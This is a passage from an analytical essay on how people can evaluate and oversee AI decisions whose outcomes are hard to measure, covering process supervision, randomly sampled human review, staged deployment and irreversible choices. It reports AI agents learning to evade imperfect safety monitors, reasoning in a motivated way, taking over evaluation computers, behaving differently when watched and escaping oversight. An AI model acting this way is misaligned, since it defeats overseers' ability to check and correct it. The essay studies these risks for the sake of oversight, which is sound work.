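Even a perfect estimate of the measured outcome can miss later harm. Suppose a new banking rule raises national income by 0.5% a year but also adds a 5% yearly chance of a crisis that costs 20% of a year's income. On average, the rule loses 0.5% a year, yet 77% of five-year trials would end without a crisis and show only the gain. A surrogate index could predict the later losses only if the rule's effect on crises showed up in the same early signs as the effects of older policies did.

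Some harms never enter the records. If a policy persuades people to work longer hours, national income rises, but that figure doesn't include the time they no longer spend caring for relatives. This problem is worse than a lack of overlap because an on-policy test doesn't solve it. Two worlds that differ only in an unrecorded harm produce the same log and the same trial results.

Someone also has to decide how much each result counts. A policy that lowers unemployment by 1 percentage point and raises inflation by 2 is an improvement if a point of unemployment matters three times as much as a point of inflation, but not if they matter equally. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that an AI that settles such trade-offs without people risks "values laundering", which means hiding a value judgment behind an appearance of neutrality.

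Gaps in measurement matter more when developers train an AI to score well on the measurements. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that receives a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns an extra 10 points, the penalty is 50 points and the monitor catches 10% of violations, the agent gains an average of 5 points per violation. If the monitor caught 25%, the agent would lose an average of 2.5 points per violation, but Baum argues that further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor.

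An AI might also interfere with the measurement. If it can alter the records of outcomes, those records aren't reliable evidence that its decisions are good. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation.

### Proofs, games and hurricanes

These difficulties mostly disappear when an evaluator can find out what an action would lead to even if nobody has taken it. A proof checker, for example, is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. It works just as well when the proof uses ideas no mathematician has had, so the mediocre mathematician doesn't need to follow the argument. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Games are similar, because developers can replay them as often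 as they like.

Weather forecasts are another favourable case. A forecast doesn't alter the storm, so the storm's path reveals the error of every forecast, including those that nobody issued. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports tests of a model on storms from 2023 and 2024, in which its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model uses data about 100 times coarser than traditional models do. How it forecasts so accurately from such data remains an open research question, but forecasters can measure its accuracy without knowing the answer.

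Like other backtests, tests on past storms can overstate a model's accuracy, but Google DeepMind's hurricane model has also done well on storms that formed later. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's errors in predicting storms' paths were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the center's. In October, conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there. The season's results are stronger evidence of the model's accuracy than this single storm.

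Even here, the usual score doesn't measure how steady the forecasts are. Lowry writes that the model's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were the most accurate but at first jumped around between updates. The center deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts, because officials use them to plan evacuations. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, says that specialists use their judgement to decide which models best capture a storm and how to blend them.

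An AI that decided whom to evacuate before a storm would be much harder to evaluate than one that only predicted the storm's path. The number of deaths depends on who left, and the records for each storm cover only what happened under the evacuation order that was given. Excellent forecasts therefore don't establish that an AI would give good evacuation orders.

### When an AI vouches for its own strategy

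If the log has no examples of a strategy, an evaluator needs an outcome model or a causal argument to estimate its results. People who can't assess the AI's reasoning may want the AI to supply that model or argument, but they can't use the log to correct its predictions about an untried strategy. Anyone who doubts the strategy therefore has the same reasons to doubt the estimate.

A second AI could check the first. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that safety arguments based on such checks tend to be circular, because they assume that the AI doing the checking is safe. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of flawed plans will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots. Baum also argues that training for reward can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody grades the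 reasoning, so a persuasive argument from the AI may come from the same training that led it to prefer the strategy.

An AI's argument can still be useful if it includes claims that people can test before adopting the strategy. Suppose the AI argues that a new wage subsidy will raise employment by leading firms to train more workers. A three-month trial in a few firms could show whether they train more workers. If they don't, the argument is wrong. If they do, the argument has passed one test, but the subsidy could still do harm in a way the AI didn't mention.

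### Supervising the steps

Supporters of *process supervision* would judge an AI by how it reaches a decision, without relying on results. They would divide a long task into steps that people can understand and check, just as a good review of medical research first finds the relevant trials and then assesses each one. This approach suits decisions whose results take decades to appear. It also gives the AI less reason to exploit a flawed measure of success, because nobody rewards it for the final result.

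*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch the errors of AI agents, so people need to supervise them while they work. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that such supervision is difficult when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale.

A common argument for checking steps is that one final result says too little about a long series of decisions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that this argument is weaker than it seems. They start with a log that records only the total reward of each trajectory. They fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals, then use it to evaluate other policies. The error this adds to a policy's estimated value is at most on the order of

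H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, C the policy's largest visitation weight, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, n the number of trajectories, and δ the chance that the bound fails. The bound assumes that the process is Markov and that the correct reward function is among the candidates.

The bound depends on C, not on the much larger weight of a whole trajectory. In the 13-day hospital example, C is 2.4 and the trajectory weight is 8,192. Up to factors polynomial in H, learning from final results therefore needs no more data than learning from a reward at each step. However, if a strategy takes actions missing from the log, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The case for process supervision is strongest for such strategies, because people may understand a step even if nobody has recorded its results.

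Human experts who check each step an AI takes rely on their own informal model of outcomes, which can also be wrong about new strategies. They would probably have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. Supporters of process supervision can reply that Go doesn't need it, because playing the game out shows which moves work, and that people should insist on understandable steps where no such test exists. Organisations that follow this advice would give up some good strategies, and a competitor that trains its AI directly on results may do better on the results it measures.

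### Reviewing a random sample of decisions

Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training AI models on people's ratings, has proposed a compromise between checking every decision and checking none. Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* summarises it as shaping a system's behaviour by what a human operator would have done if involved. His essay *human in the counterfactual loop* explains the procedure:

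1. When the system needs human feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, the system consults a person, who may take a long time to answer.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted, and uses this prediction to make the decision.

Because the system can't predict the coin flip, the cases that people review are a random sample of all its decisions, including any that follow new strategies. A related essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains that the system therefore can't pick out the cases it will be trained on and behave well only in those. If it learns continuously from the reviews, it can also adapt as conditions change.

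The random sample is good for measuring common faults but too small to find rare ones quickly. A system that makes 10 million decisions a day would send 100 of them for review. If one decision in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would find the first after about 100 days, by which time the system would have made about 100,000 harmful decisions.

A more basic objection is that the procedure measures whether people approve of a decision, not whether it works. A reviewer may reject a brilliant economic policy or approve one with a hidden flaw. Christiano accepts that the system can still make any mistake a human overseer would have made, but he replies that reviewers can think for much longer than someone who has to decide on the spot. He suggests recording the circumstances of some decisions and testing whether the AI or an unaided person better predicts what people conclude after long deliberation.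 However, those conclusions can also be wrong about a policy that nobody has tried.

Christiano also notes that any oversight depends on the system to "go along with it". A flexible system that tried to remove people from the process would have many opportunities. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano now thinks better methods of grading AI systems will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control.

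### Trust from a record on checkable tasks

If an AI has been right about thousands of proofs and forecasts, it seems reasonable to give some weight to its advice on questions that people can't check. A thousand correct answers without a mistake would put its error rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided that the next task comes from the same population. But the record has no overlap with tasks that people can't check, since by definition it doesn't include them, so this bound doesn't apply to those tasks.

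Good performance may not carry over even between similar tasks. According to Lowry, the European AI weather model looked as promising as Google DeepMind's at predicting hurricanes' paths in 2025, but its predictions of their strength were worse than a simple historical average. Its developers introduced a correction that cut this error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it has not yet been shown to work in live use. Forecasters noticed the weakness only because they could measure each storm's strength.

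*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents often know when someone is evaluating them and act differently as a result. A capable system could avoid obvious violations but commit ones that people can't detect. Its record would then show only how it behaves when observed.

One way to answer both objections is to spend heavily on checking some of the hard tasks. A government could ask the AI for advice on 1,000 questions, then randomly choose 20 for a long investigation or a full trial. If the government chose them only after receiving the advice, the AI couldn't save its best work for those 20. The AI would also have to predict the result before each trial, which would build a record of how well it predicts the effects of its own new strategies. Evaluators would still have to extrapolate from strategies that are safe enough to try to those that aren't.

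A reply to *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* warns that training ever smarter systems only on checkable tasks, where the world supplies feedback, could produce systems that are very good at predicting and manipulating whatever people can observe.

### Introducing an AI in randomised stages

An organisation can also create the missing overlap. Suppose an employment office that advises 100,000 people a year lets an AI choose the advice for a random 1% of them. If the AI always gives certain advice in a given situation and the staff never do, that advice now has a propensity of 1% there instead of zero. If the results are good enough, the office raises the share to 10%, which reduces the largest importance weight from 100 to 10. If about half of the people find jobs, the standard error of the difference in job-finding rates between people advised by the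 AI and people advised by staff falls from 1.6 percentage points to about 0.5.

The office randomises the decisions and records the propensities, so nobody has to understand the AI's reasoning or trust its predictions. If the AI's advice turns out badly at the first stage, it has affected only 1,000 people, and the office can stop.

Christiano's *low stakes alignment* sets out when this kind of learning is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. An AI that keeps learning from its results may then do badly for a while whenever conditions change, but the damage stays small. His goal is for its total shortfall, compared with an AI that does what people want, to be at most on the order of

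ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions before the AI can learn from a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. This bound is provable for certain simple learning problems, and Christiano gives a less formal argument that neural networks should behave similarly.

Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per decision, ρk/√T. If the AI makes one decision a day and learns from it before the next, k is 1, and after 400 days the average is about 5% of ρ, ignoring constant factors. If an economic adviser makes monthly decisions and waits five years for each result, k is 60. The average then falls below ρ only after 3,600 months, or 300 years, when √T exceeds 60, and until then the bound allows every decision to be as bad as possible.

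Quick results don't guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that a society in which every big change is slow could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. If each of 1,000 changes reduced something valuable by 0.1%, only 37% would remain, but a separate trial of each change would probably miss such a small effect. An organisation could reduce this risk by withholding all the changes from a control group for many years. Comparing that group with everyone else would reveal the combined loss, as long as someone measured the right thing and the changes didn't indirectly affect the control group.

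Early stages of deployment can't show how an AI would behave with more power. An AI may have nothing to gain from misusing its position when it advises 1% of people, but it might once it advises everyone. Choosing the 1% at random doesn't remove this difference, because the AI may know how much it controls. The organisation can make the last stage more like the first by limiting what the AI could do even at full deployment.

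### Decisions that can't be undone

Staged trials work by making mistakes that people can tolerate. When one decision could cause a disaster, ρ is as large as everything at stake, so Christiano's bound gives no useful assurance. His definition of low stakes requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that it may be impossible to undo a consequential action once an agent has taken it.

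Trials can't safely establish that a disaster is very unlikely. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per decision, an evaluator needs about 3,000 decisions without a disaster. If the risk were exactly 1 in 1,000, that many decisions would have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster.

A decision that people can make only once is even harder to judge by its outcome, because there is no control group and the result arrives too late to change the choice. Suppose an AI recommends releasing engineered mosquitoes that spread a gene through the wild population to stop it from carrying malaria. Even a release in one village could spread the gene across the continent, so it wouldn't be a small trial. A pessimistic rule would reject the plan because its worst case is so bad, whether or not the plan would work.

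Scientists could first release engineered mosquitoes that can't reproduce. That would show whether the altered insects survive in the wild and still carry malaria, and the experiment would end when they died. It wouldn't show whether the gene would pass to other species, so the main reason for caution would remain untested.
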